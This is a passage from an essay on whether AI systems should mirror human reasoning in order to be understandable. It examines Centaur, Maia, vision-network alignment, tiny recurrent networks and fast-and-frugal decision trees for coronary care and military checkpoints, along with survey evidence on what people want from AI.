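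A machine that agreed with the officer in every case would share her errors. But real machines agree with people only some of the time, and two systems that each judge 80% of loans correctly can be wrong about different loans.

### As-if models, process models and Marr's levels

Patrzyk, Link and Marewski (2017) distinguish two kinds of model in *Human-like machines*. An as-if model is meant only to perform a task as well as people do, or to make the same decisions. A process model is also meant to reproduce the mental operations people use to decide. To classify a picture, for example, it would have to combine information the way people do. Patrzyk and colleagues want designers to build process models because they expect people to find them easier to understand.

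The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) drew a more general distinction between three levels at which a system that processes information can be described. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what procedure it follows. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child and a computer that add 27 and 35 solve the same problem, but the child works with decimal digits and carries a one, while the computer works in binary. Their physical parts also differ, with neurons in the child and transistors in the computer.

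An as-if model matches people at the computational level at best, and it may not even do that, because it can copy people's decisions without anyone knowing what problem they were trying to solve. A process model has to match people at the algorithmic level, though it doesn't have to be made of neurons. This level includes both representations and procedure, so a machine could share people's representations but process them quite differently.

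### Two machines that always agree with a person

An experiment reanalysed in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference. Participants chose between two products after seeing how four experts had rated each one, either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). Some experts were more reliable than others.

Suppose a shopper called Nora is choosing between two products rated by four experts. She starts with the most reliable expert. If that expert prefers one product, she takes it and ignores the other experts. If not, she moves on to the next most reliable expert. Psychologists call this rule "take-the-best". One machine follows these steps. Another multiplies each product's four ratings by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, adds up the results and picks the product with the higher total. The two machines always pick the same product,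 because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. If only the top expert likes product A and the other three all like product B, A still wins by 1 to 0.875. Binz and colleagues used these weights to represent take-the-best in their analysis.

No record of such choices, however long, could show which machine works as Nora does, but new kinds of problem might. If the experts gave marks out of ten, and the top expert gave A 6 and B 5 while the next gave A 0 and B 10, Nora would choose A. If the remaining experts gave both products zero, the adding machine would choose B by 10 to 6. An engineer could restore the agreement by making the weights fall more steeply, so this kind of evidence can rule out a particular formula but not adding in general.

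Evidence about the process is more useful. Researchers could cover the ratings and record which ones Nora uncovers. She often needs only two, whereas the adding machine needs all eight. They could time her, since she should take longer when the top experts don't distinguish between the products. They could also change or remove parts of each machine and see what happens.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Rathkopf, 2026) recommends adding evidence about mechanisms to behavioural experiments on language models. It also warns against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a strategy as not genuinely competent because people don't use it. Neural networks recognise objects about as accurately as people, but Bowers and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence that the networks do so in a similar way. Their 2023 article, which *Severe testing of deep learning models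 of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses, calls for severe tests, meaning tests that a model would probably fail if it worked differently from people.

The adding machine is also fully comprehensible, although it doesn't follow Nora's steps. Someone could train a large neural network to make the same choices, but nobody could understand how it made them. So people can understand a machine that doesn't follow human steps, and a machine's agreement with a person doesn't show whether people can understand it.

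### The same results: Centaur

Binz and colleagues built Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. For training, they compiled Psych-101, a data set of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and usually what happened next. They left Llama's weights unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, to predict the choices.

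Centaur was tested on the tenth of participants whose data had been kept out of its training. Its average score was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to a person's actual choice, so lower is better. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did better on a familiar task with a new cover story and on another task with a third option added.

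The specialised models were at some disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each individual, but here each model had to use the same settings for everyone. Centaur's range is still impressive. The dispute is mostly about what its predictions are based on.

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can partly predict the next choice from earlier ones without using any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialised models even when they removed the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, but did worse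 than with the original text.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The test with the letter J does not seem to support this, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do. If the transcript shows her repeatedly pressing other keys, a good predictor should expect her to keep ignoring the instruction. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes Centaur better, as a model that reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and tries to complete it, without taking part in the experiment.

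In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested the shortcut explanation on eight of them. When they removed the instructions from 27 experiments, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback participants received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models predicted worse than guessing.

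So past choices were not enough for these models, and the same is probably true of Centaur. But a model that only lacks information should do no worse than guessing, so the odd wording probably made their predictions worse too. In that case, the test exaggerates how much they normally depend on the missing details.

Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them throughout a task. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a task in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials, but when it plays by itself, it tends to stick with one option. When Centaur continued from its own choices, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched options.

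The benchmark for this task was a simulated learner, though people and animals do switch after several trials. In another task, Centaur failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task, but they used different measures. The disagreement suggests that a model can match some averages of human behaviour without matching the pattern an experiment is designed to reveal.

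Centaur also lacks ordinary human limits. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Bowers (2025) reported on social media that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits without a mistake. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when told to. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that even if Centaur behaved more like a person in such tests, it is unclear what theoretical insight would follow.

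Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it. This is different evidence from timing Nora, because a separate statistical formula converted the uncertainty into a time. The result shows that Centaur tends to be less certain about choices that take people longer, but not that it takes more steps to make them.

A more basic objection is that Centaur could have fitted almost any behaviour. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out that a real theory of the mind rules some possibilities out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. They argue that Centaur could learn to predict data from imaginary people whose memories worked that way. Centaur is therefore a very large as-if model. Oh and Gobet also call their own models as-if models, which do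 not explain how a choice comes about.

### Can people read Centaur?

*AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an announcement from Helmholtz Munich, where Centaur was developed, says that the model combines a transparent explanation of thought with reliable prediction. The scientific paper is more careful and uses Centaur as a black box against which researchers can check other models that people can read.

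The paper demonstrates this with the product ratings. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain participants' choices. One explanation it gave was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had not. In each case, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average, the score improved to 71.7.

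The final formula predicts these choices about as well as Centaur, and a reader can follow it. Centaur helped the researchers find it, which is a valuable use for an opaque model, but Centaur itself remained just as hard to understand. A smaller version would not solve the problem either. One of Oh and Gobet's models matched their reproduction of Centaur on familiar experiments with less than a hundredth as many weights, but it still had about 600 million.

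### The same errors: Maia

A machine can match people's results without making the same errors. Chess sites, for example, limit how many moves ahead their programs search so that ordinary players have a chance of winning. A program weakened this way may win as often as an average player but make different mistakes.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 versions of the chess program Stockfish, each with a different search limit. All of them matched the moves of strong players better than those of weak players. The strongest version was the best at predicting the moves of even fairly weak players.

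The researchers then built Maia, nine neural networks that each learned from 12 million online games between players of similar ability. Maia predicts the move a person would make rather than looking for the best one. Each network was most accurate for players at about the level it had learned from, and the best reached 53% accuracy. Stockfish never got above 41%, and Leela, which had learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's bad moves. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a later version that covers different levels with a single network and predicts moves more accurately.

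An accuracy of 53% is better than it may sound, because people of the same ability often play different moves in the same position and no single prediction could be right for all of them. Maia clearly captures something about how people go wrong that weaker versions of Stockfish do not.

A chess player might reason that if she takes the knight, her opponent will take her queen. Maia predicts human moves directly from the current position and the last few moves, without trying out possible replies. Adding a short search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. This doesn't rule out that people look ahead, since they may do so very differently from a chess program. But Maia can predict many human mistakes without reproducing the deliberation that led to them. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) likewise notes that Maia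 does not explicitly model the thinking behind people's moves.

If Maia predicts that a player will lose her queen, the network gives her a likely move but no reason for it. She might still anticipate Maia by asking herself what she would play, which could make it a more predictable opponent than Stockfish. That would be a benefit, but it would come from her knowledge of players like herself, not from insight into the network. The 2020 experiments measured how well Maia predicts people, but not how well people predict Maia.

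### Similar representations: vision networks

A vision network represents each picture internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers can compare these representations with people's by asking which of three pictures is the odd one out. For the network, they calculate how similar two pictures are by multiplying the numbers at the same position in each list and adding up the products. The odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair.

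*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that networks often capture the similarity of closely related things, such as dog breeds, but do worse with broad categories. One network's representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits, apparently because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

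To correct this, the researchers adjusted the representations of one network, the teacher, to fit a data set of 4.7 million human odd-one-out judgements. They used the teacher to judge 10 million new sets of three pictures, then trained other networks to match its judgements and its uncertainty. Before this training, the networks agreed with the majority of people on 36% to 57% of sets from broadly different categories, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards, they agreed on 66% to 69%. By the researchers' measure, agreement among people was only 62%, because individuals often differ from the majority.

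In the networks' representations, lizards ended up close to other animals. The networks usually became better at classifying pictures from a single example of each class, and they were more uncertain about sets of pictures that people took longer to judge. Human-like representations can therefore make a network more useful. Muttenthaler and colleagues also hope for more interpretable systems, but they did not test whether people could follow the networks' judgements any better.

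Even if a network matches human judgements of how similar pictures are, this does not give any individual number in its lists a meaning, such as "this is an animal". Each picture's list of numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Rotating all the arrows together changes almost every number but keeps the similarity between any two pictures exactly the same, so infinitely many different lists can produce the same human-like similarities. The network therefore still fails Lipton's test of decomposability, which requires each part to make sense by itself.

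Similar representations can also arise from different processing. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that the last layer best matched people's judgements in networks of one design, while the middle layers matched best in some networks of another design, trained on pictures with text. *MAME*, a study of which changes to an image people can see, found that networks resembled people in their response to high-level features but not in the early stages of processing. Comparing only the most human-like layer would miss these differences.

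### The same steps: very small recurrent networks

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained very small networks so that people might be able to read them as a series of mental steps. Each network learned to predict the choices of one animal or person in a simple task with rewards. A recurrent network remembers by carrying numbers over from one step to the next. Many of these networks had only one to four units, so they carried over only one to four numbers.

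In one task, a monkey chooses between two options, A and B. One pays out more often than the other, and from time to time they swap. A network with one unit can summarise everything it remembers as a preference:

L = log(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B)

If L is 0, the monkey is equally likely to choose either option. If L is about 1.1, it will choose A 75% of the time. There are four possible outcomes, since the monkey chooses A or B and either gets a reward or doesn't. Each outcome has its own curve, which shows how much L changes from any starting value. Suppose L is 1.1, the monkey chooses B and gets a reward, and the curve for that outcome gives a change of −1.5. L falls to −0.4, so the chance of choosing A next time falls from 75% to 40%.

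Four curves on one graph thus describe everything the network does. A reader can ignore its dozens of weights, because the curves already show their combined effect. Having only one number to keep track of makes this possible, and it makes the network simulatable in Lipton's sense.

The curves also showed that when a choice went unrewarded, the monkey's preference moved towards indifference. An ideal reasoner who knew that one of the two options was always better would have treated the failure of one as evidence for the other, but the monkey did not. A network with two units also showed that the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Adding this drift to a standard model of learning made it predict the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

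The small networks predicted choices better than classical models that kept track of the same number of quantities. One to four units were enough to predict the animals' choices. In three tasks with almost 3,900 human participants, networks with 5 to 20 units gave the best predictions, though those with two to four units still predicted choices better than classical models of the same size. Nobody can draw the full behaviour of 20 interacting units on a graph, so the researchers used approximate linear formulas to summarise how preferences changed. A reader may therefore have to choose between a network she can follow and a larger one that predicts people better.

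It is less certain that the networks go through the same steps as the animals and people they predict. The researchers fitted them only to choices, and choices alone could not distinguish Nora's method from the adding machine's. The drift in the monkey's preferences is a precise and useful hypothesis about its thinking, but a different process might produce the same choices. Strictly speaking, the networks are as-if models that suggest process models. To confirm the steps are the same, researchers would need evidence from brain activity, timing or the use of information.

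Giving a network human limits may make it more human-like. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* reports that recurrent networks without such limits found an optimal strategy that differed greatly from what people did. The network that best reproduced people's responses had all the limits the researchers had inferred from human behaviour, including a limited working memory. This makes it more plausible that the network and people go through similar steps, though the evidence still comes from behaviour.

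People might not be able to follow a machine even if they knew it went through the same steps as a person. A simulation of every neuron in Nora's brain would go through all her steps, but a printout of the simulation would be much harder to understand than the weights of the loan network. Her method for choosing products is easy to follow because someone can describe it at Marr's algorithmic level in a few steps, using familiar ideas such as "the most reliable expert". There may be no such short description of how she recognises a face.

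People may be unable to understand a machine even when it matches human results, errors or representations, as with Centaur, Maia and the aligned vision networks. Matching the steps of human thought helps only when there are few steps and the reader can understand what each one means. The tiny networks come close to this on simple tasks, mainly because they are so small, but Ji-An and colleagues did not test whether other people could use the graphs to predict new choices.

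## The argument that machines should reason as people do

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), an influential proposal, was mainly meant to help machines learn. It describes a neural network that needed about 924 hours of play to learn an Atari video game. A person can pick up one such game, Frostbite, by watching an experienced player for a few minutes and then playing a few rounds.

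Lake and colleagues thought the networks of the time learned slowly because they only recognised patterns, finding features that tend to go with a label or a reward. People also build models of what causes what, and use them to explain what they see, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan. They therefore recommended giving machines some abilities that children have very early, including a rough understanding of how objects move and of what other people want and believe. For example, a machine could assume that people seek rewards, avoid effort and harm, and choose efficient ways to reach their goals, and then use their actions to work out what they want. Someone who sees an expert steer around the birds in the video game Frostbite can infer that birds are dangerous without losing a life to one.

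Lake and colleagues wrote that these models should support "explanation and understanding", by which they meant explanations of the world that the machine would use to learn and plan. They did not pursue the separate question of whether people could understand the machine. They also considered it perfectly reasonable to build AI without any inspiration from human thought.

### The reply by Patrzyk, Link and Marewski

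The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017 with 27 commentaries. In one of them, Patrzyk and colleagues agreed that engineers can learn from human intelligence, but argued that, besides performing like a human, a machine should decide in a way that the people who deal with it can understand. They said the way to achieve this is to copy how people decide.

Patrzyk and colleagues give the example of a picture in which one person is killing another, or is about to. A program that reasons from costs and rewards would probably conclude that one of them wants the other dead. The researchers don't say that this is wrong, but a human viewer would see either a legal execution or a murder, depending on who she thinks the killer is. A sheriff and a contract killer may have the same goal but different roles and obligations. Anyone using the program would also want to know why it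 chose one interpretation. "He prefers the other man dead" can't explain that choice, because it is equally true of the sheriff and the contract killer.

The commentary is only a few pages long and doesn't set out its argument formally, but it seems to need three premises:

1. People judge an agent by how it decides as well as by what it decides.
2. People find reasoning like their own easier to follow than unfamiliar reasoning.
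3. Simple rules can capture how people reason.

If all three are true, people should be able to understand a machine that follows those rules, and they will care that they can.

Premise 1 explains why the machine's reasoning matters even when its decisions are good. Premises 2 and 3 are supposed to show that copying human reasoning makes a machine comprehensible, and they have to hold for the same tasks. If people recognise a murder by something other than simple rules, a machine that copied them faithfully might be as hard to follow as any neural network. Patrzyk and colleagues ran no experiment and relied on earlier research, especially on fast-and-frugal trees, the short sequences of yes-or-no questions they recommend as a model for machines.

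### A fast-and-frugal tree for coronary care

The standard example comes from a rural hospital in Michigan. When a patient arrived with serious chest pain, a doctor had to choose between the coronary care unit and an ordinary bed with monitoring. *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* (Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that doctors sent about 90% of these patients to the unit, although only 25% of those admitted there had a heart attack. It attributes this to defensive medicine, since patients can sue a doctor for doing too little but not for doing too much. The unit became overcrowded, and patients who didn't need to be there risked catching an infection.

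Researchers first gave the doctors a chart called the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument. The doctor checked for combinations of seven symptoms and test results, found the right figures among some 50 probabilities and entered them into a pocket calculator. Many doctors disliked the chart because it was complicated and they couldn't see how it worked. Two researchers, Lee Green and David Mehr, then devised a tree with three questions:

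1. Does the electrocardiogram show a certain anomaly, a change in the "ST segment"? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit. If not, go on.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, assign an ordinary bed. If so, go on.
3. Is any of five other factors present, such as an earlier heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin? If so, send the patient to the unit. If not, assign an ordinary bed.

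*Heuristic decision making in medicine* (Marewski and Gigerenzer, 2012), which shares an author with the commentary, breaks every tree of this kind into three rules. The search rule is to look up the facts in order of importance, the stopping rule is to stop as soon as one fact allows a decision, and the decision rule is to classify the patient by that fact alone.

Suppose a man who takes nitroglycerin comes in because he is short of breath. Under the search rule, the doctor first checks his electrocardiogram. It shows no change in the ST segment, so she asks about his main complaint. Since this isn't chest pain, the stopping rule ends the search and the decision rule gives him an ordinary bed. She never asks about nitroglycerin, although taking it would have sent him to the coronary care unit if his main complaint had been chest pain. The doctor can tell him exactly which answer determined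 where he went, and a colleague who thinks the tree is wrong to ignore his medication knows exactly what to object to. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, but a doctor using this tree has only four routes to remember.

According to Wegwarth and colleagues, the doctors' judgement had been no better than chance, or slightly worse. The tree assigned a larger share of the patients who went on to have heart attacks to the unit than the doctors or the chart did, and it produced comparatively few false alarms. The comparison may be unfair to the chart, whose developers had tested it on several thousand patients in New England, where Wegwarth and colleagues acknowledge it might have outperformed the tree.

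The idea for the tree came from a trial that went wrong. In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997), doctors in training received the charts one week and went without them the next. Having a chart made no difference to where they sent patients. But the odds of a patient going to the unit had already fallen by more than 80% at least six months before the trial, after the doctors learned about the chart at a departmental conference. They had become as accurate as the chart at its best, whether or not they used it. Green and Mehr suggest that the doctors had learned which facts to concentrate on and didn't need the probabilities.

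This is good evidence that a few facts can be enough, although the study covered only 292 patients. It is weaker evidence that machines should copy human thought. Using their own judgement, the doctors had sent nearly everyone to the coronary care unit, which was the problem the tree was meant to solve. They may have followed something like the tree once they knew about the chart, but equally good results don't show that they asked the same questions in the same order.

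### A fast-and-frugal tree for military checkpoints

Patrzyk and colleagues also cite a tree for soldiers who have to judge whether an approaching vehicle is hostile. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, developed it from military literature and interviews with German instructors and soldiers with combat experience. It works as follows:

1. If the vehicle has more than one occupant, classify it as nonhostile. Otherwise, go on.
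2. If the driver does not slow down, stop or move aside when told to, classify the vehicle as hostile. Otherwise, go on.
3. If there is a further sign of danger, such as a match with an intelligence report about a suspect car, classify the vehicle as hostile. Otherwise, classify it as nonhostile.

The experts considered the number of occupants by far the best clue, because insurgents would be unlikely to waste several suicide attackers on one car.

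Keller and Katsikopoulos then applied the finished tree to 1,060 military reports from Afghanistan that WikiLeaks had published, covering 2004 to 2009. Seven described successful suicide attacks. In the other 1,053 cases the vehicles were not hostile, but 204 civilians were injured or killed. According to Keller and Katsikopoulos, the tree would have reduced this number by more than 60%, to 78.

| Nonhostile vehicles | Number of vehicles | Actual civilian casualties | Casualties if soldiers had used the tree |
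|---|---|---|---|
| Several occupants | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| One occupant, did not comply | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| One occupant, complied | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| One occupant, complied, further sign of danger | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The figure of 78 is the number of civilian vehicles with one person inside that the tree would have classified as hostile. The calculation assumes that soldiers would have hit every one of these drivers and nobody else. This overstates the casualties among lone drivers, since the 74 who did not comply suffered 10. It also leaves out casualties in full cars, though soldiers might well fire at one that keeps coming after a warning shot. No soldier used the tree in any of these incidents, so its effect in the field is unknown.

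No one can say how many attackers the tree would have caught, because the reports of the seven attacks mention only one attacker in each vehicle and give none of the other clues. A lone attacker who slowed down when told to and matched no intelligence report would get through, as would two attackers in one car. Keller and Katsikopoulos anticipate that attackers might travel in pairs and say that the tree could be adapted.

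The study also raises a problem for the idea that machines should mirror people. The soldiers in the reports were already following a simpler rule than the tree. If a vehicle did not comply, they almost always escalated, for example from shouting to a warning shot, and they stopped as soon as it complied. The tree would have saved lives because it differs from this rule. The soldiers' rule ignored the number of occupants, although nine-tenths of the casualties involved vehicles with several. A machine that mirrored the soldiers would have been very easy to understand, but it would have repeated their mistakes.

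Defenders of mirroring can reply that the tree does reflect the reasoning of some people, the experts. That seems fair, but designers then have to decide which people to copy, and they can't choose by resemblance alone.

### Do people care how a machine decides?

Premise 1 is probably the safest of the three. The difference between an execution and a murder shows that people care about more than the outcome. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that calls for AI that reasons as its users do, cites further evidence from military medics. The medics were willing to let a colleague decide which patients to treat first even if that colleague would accept somewhat more or less personal risk than they would. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who put patients from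 his own group first.

Keswani and colleagues also asked 150 people in the United States directly what they wanted from AI. The participants read about three kinds of system:

- "Process-Hidden AI" cannot give an accurate account of how it reached its output.
- "Machine-Reasoning AI" gives an accurate account, but its reasoning "can feel unfamiliar or foreign to human ways of thinking".
- "Human-Reasoning AI" gives an accurate account, and its reasoning mirrors "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

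The researchers told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate. Asked whether they could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, 86.6% said yes. This was an easy question to say yes to, because a single scenario was enough.

The answers about particular tasks are more informative. A statistically significant majority preferred Human-Reasoning AI in 5 of 16 domains, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, decisions about bail, and military targeting. People leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting credit card fraud. They were least likely to care which system they got for predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. Premise 1 therefore seems true of some judgements and not others. It holds best where moral considerations are involved, much as Patrzyk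 and colleagues would expect.

The descriptions probably pushed people towards the human option, since "thoughtful" and "informed" sound more favourable than "foreign". Many participants also seem to have misread the choice. When they explained their thinking, they often said they would want to know how the AI had arrived at its answer, which Machine-Reasoning AI would also have told them. Some people who appeared to want human reasoning may therefore have wanted any honest explanation.

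### Is familiar reasoning easier to follow?

The survey's support does not extend to premise 2, because a preference for human reasoning doesn't show that people would understand it better. Nobody in the survey had to follow a machine's reasoning or predict what it would do. Keswani and colleagues think that familiar reasoning is likely to be easier to understand, but they say this hypothesis "has not been tested directly".

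The study's own results suggest that people have reasons besides comprehensibility for preferring human-like reasoning. Participants ranked six systems for deciding whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident and which patient should receive a kidney. Human-Reasoning AI that participants could modify came first, the same system without that option came second, and modifiable Machine-Reasoning AI came third. The survey described all three as easy to understand, so ease of understanding can't explain why the Human-Reasoning versions ranked higher. People may want a machine that acts on their behalf to do so for reasons they share. The survey also included no human-like system that was hard to understand, so participants never had to choose between human-like reasoning and comprehensibility.

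Another part of the survey asked people how much various qualities would increase their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5. A clear explanation mattered 0.80 points more in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, and correction of the user's own errors and biases mattered 0.76 points more. The difference was only 0.37 points for a machine that decides in a similar way to the user. So people don't want an exact copy of their own reasoning. Keswani and colleagues allow for this by asking for AI that reasons as its users would with enough time and information, which is a more attractive goal but much harder to check.

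The indirect evidence they cite for premise 2 is of uneven quality. Some comes from research showing that people tend to interpret someone else's thinking by comparing it with their own, and that setting their own perspective aside takes effort. Understanding unfamiliar machine reasoning plausibly takes a similar effort, but this extrapolates from human minds to a very different kind of system.

Other evidence comes from doctors. In one study, some clinicians expected systems with human-like strategies to be easier to interpret, and in another, physicians especially favoured explanations that mirrored their natural way of thinking. These findings show what doctors expect and prefer, but do not test their understanding. A third study found that dermatologists trusted an AI for diagnosing melanoma more when its reasons overlapped more with their own. This result concerns the reasons for actual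 diagnoses, but it can be explained in several ways. A dermatologist may follow familiar reasons more easily. She may also trust the machine because it agrees with her. If she and the machine have overlooked the same warning sign, their overlapping reasons will make her more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

The most relevant study that Keswani and colleagues mention found that experts struggled to interpret explanations of AI that did not fit the practices of their discipline. But an explanation can fail to fit a discipline because it uses unfamiliar terms, an unfamiliar kind of chart or unfamiliar reasoning, and only the last of these bears on premise 2. Familiar terms do help. The students tested by Muggleton and colleagues did better with "mother" and "father" than with "q1" and "q2". That is a reason for machines to use people's vocabulary, but it does not show whether they also have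 to follow the same reasoning steps as people.

### Can simple rules capture human reasoning?

A good deal of evidence supports premise 3. Keller and Katsikopoulos cite a review of 45 studies which found that people very often choose things such as apartments and microwaves by a single feature or by going through a few features in order. *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* reports that clinicians frequently use simple rules of thumb instead of working through the long lists of criteria in official guidelines. In earlier interviews by Keswani and some of his colleagues, many people described rules with thresholds that a weighted sum could not represent.

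*Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making* provides perhaps the best support for the argument. It describes a rule for infantry decisions, developed with British Army experts, that predicted about 80% of the experts' decisions from only three clues. Junior officers who were taught the rule were as accurate as others who used standard military methods, and found the task less mentally demanding. However, the comparison group used a longer, analytic method, so the benefit may have come from the rule's brevity rather than its resemblance to the experts' decisions. To test this, the researchers would have needed to teach another group an equally short rule that no expert followed.

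A rule can predict 80% of people's decisions without describing how they made them. Marewski and Gigerenzer discuss a study of family doctors who decided whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to hypothetical patients. A fast-and-frugal tree fitted the doctors' decisions well, but a regression model, which weighs all the facts at once, fitted them equally well. The doctors could have used either method, or another one, so the tree's good fit doesn't show that they reasoned that way. Asking the doctors would not fully settle how they decided, because people often know less about their own reasons than they think.

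Some judgements seem to involve much more than rules. *Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019) reports that, at one point, soldiers at coalition checkpoints in Iraq killed or wounded an average of one civilian a day. Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq* summarises his finding, from 154 declassified incident reports, that feelings and racial assumptions, as well as conscious rules, shaped soldiers' decisions about lethal force. The reports from Afghanistan might look different in this light. A soldier may sincerely write that he fired because a car failed to comply, yet fear may have affected whether he thought it was slowing down. A rule about compliance explains why he fired once he thought the car wasn't slowing down, but not how he formed that impression.

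The same gap exists in every fast-and-frugal tree. Keller and Katsikopoulos say that rules of this kind rely on basic psychological capacities such as recognising patterns. The coronary tree begins with an anomaly in the electrocardiogram, but someone has to see the anomaly first, and the tree doesn't explain how. Similarly, it would be easy to write a tree that separates executions from murders by whether the killer is carrying out a court's sentence, but it is hard to tell that from a picture. If a neural network makes that judgement, the most important step will be unreadable even though people can read the tree built on it.

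Lake and colleagues identify another obstacle in the paper on which Patrzyk and colleagues are commenting. Suppose a machine judges social situations by the rule that anyone who blocks another person's path is being hostile. The rule will be wrong if the person blocked is a villain, or if he is walking towards a box that contains something dangerous. But if he knows about the danger and wants the box anyway, the blocker is perhaps being paternalistic. Each case needs another exception, and the rule soon becomes what Lake and colleagues call "gnarled". Patrzyk and colleagues recommend simple rules for exactly this sort of situation.

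The alternative that Lake and colleagues prefer can cover all of these cases by assuming only that people choose efficient ways to reach their goals, given what they believe. Anyone can understand this principle, but human social judgement may still be complicated to carry out. To apply the principle, a machine has to calculate which combination of goals and beliefs would best explain what it has observed, and a person could hardly check that calculation by hand for a realistic scene.

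Premise 3 seems true of many decisions in which people combine a few facts they already have, but doubtful for perception and for social situations with many possible complications. Keswani and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the project, also warn that models that capture human reasoning in one setting often fail in others.

### Does simplicity do all the work?

A sceptic may argue that fast-and-frugal trees are easy to understand because they contain at most a few questions, not because they are human-like. Rudin's case for interpretable models supports this view. She prefers them to explanations of opaque models because such explanations may not reflect what the model does, and this reasoning doesn't require a model to resemble human thought. A loan scorecard, for example, is readable whether or not loan officers think in points.

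Keswani and colleagues note that Rudin denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, which is the usual worry about simple models. Research on fast-and-frugal trees broadly supports her, at least for data that fit in a table. Keller and Katsikopoulos describe a comparison on 30 data sets in which researchers trained models on some of the cases and tested them on the rest. With the largest share of cases used for training, the best standard model was right 82% of the time and the best tree 78%. With the smallest share, the scores were 76% and 75%. A complicated model can fit accidental features of its training cases, and this lowers its accuracy more when there are few of them.

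Defenders of mirroring rely on examples that also fit the sceptic's view. *The power of simplicity* says that the Michigan doctors disliked the chart because they did not understand it. The tree that replaced it was shorter and supposedly closer to how doctors think, and either difference could explain why it was easier to use. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted a formula's output best when it had two visible features, even though most buyers do not value a home by its floor area and number of bathrooms alone.

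Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the coronary tree with a points score that gives exactly the same results. The score would give 4 points for the electrocardiogram anomaly, 2 for chest pain as the main complaint and 1 if any of the other factors is present, and a total of 3 or more would send the patient to the coronary care unit. The anomaly is enough by itself, chest pain needs one of the other factors, and those factors are never enough alone. Both versions are short and use the same medical terms, but only the tree lets a doctor stop after one or two facts. If doctors who studied the tree predicted new cases better than doctors who studied the score, this would be direct evidence that the form of the reasoning matters. Researchers would first have to establish which facts doctors look at and when they stop, because if psychologists are wrong about how doctors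 think, the score might be the more human-like version.

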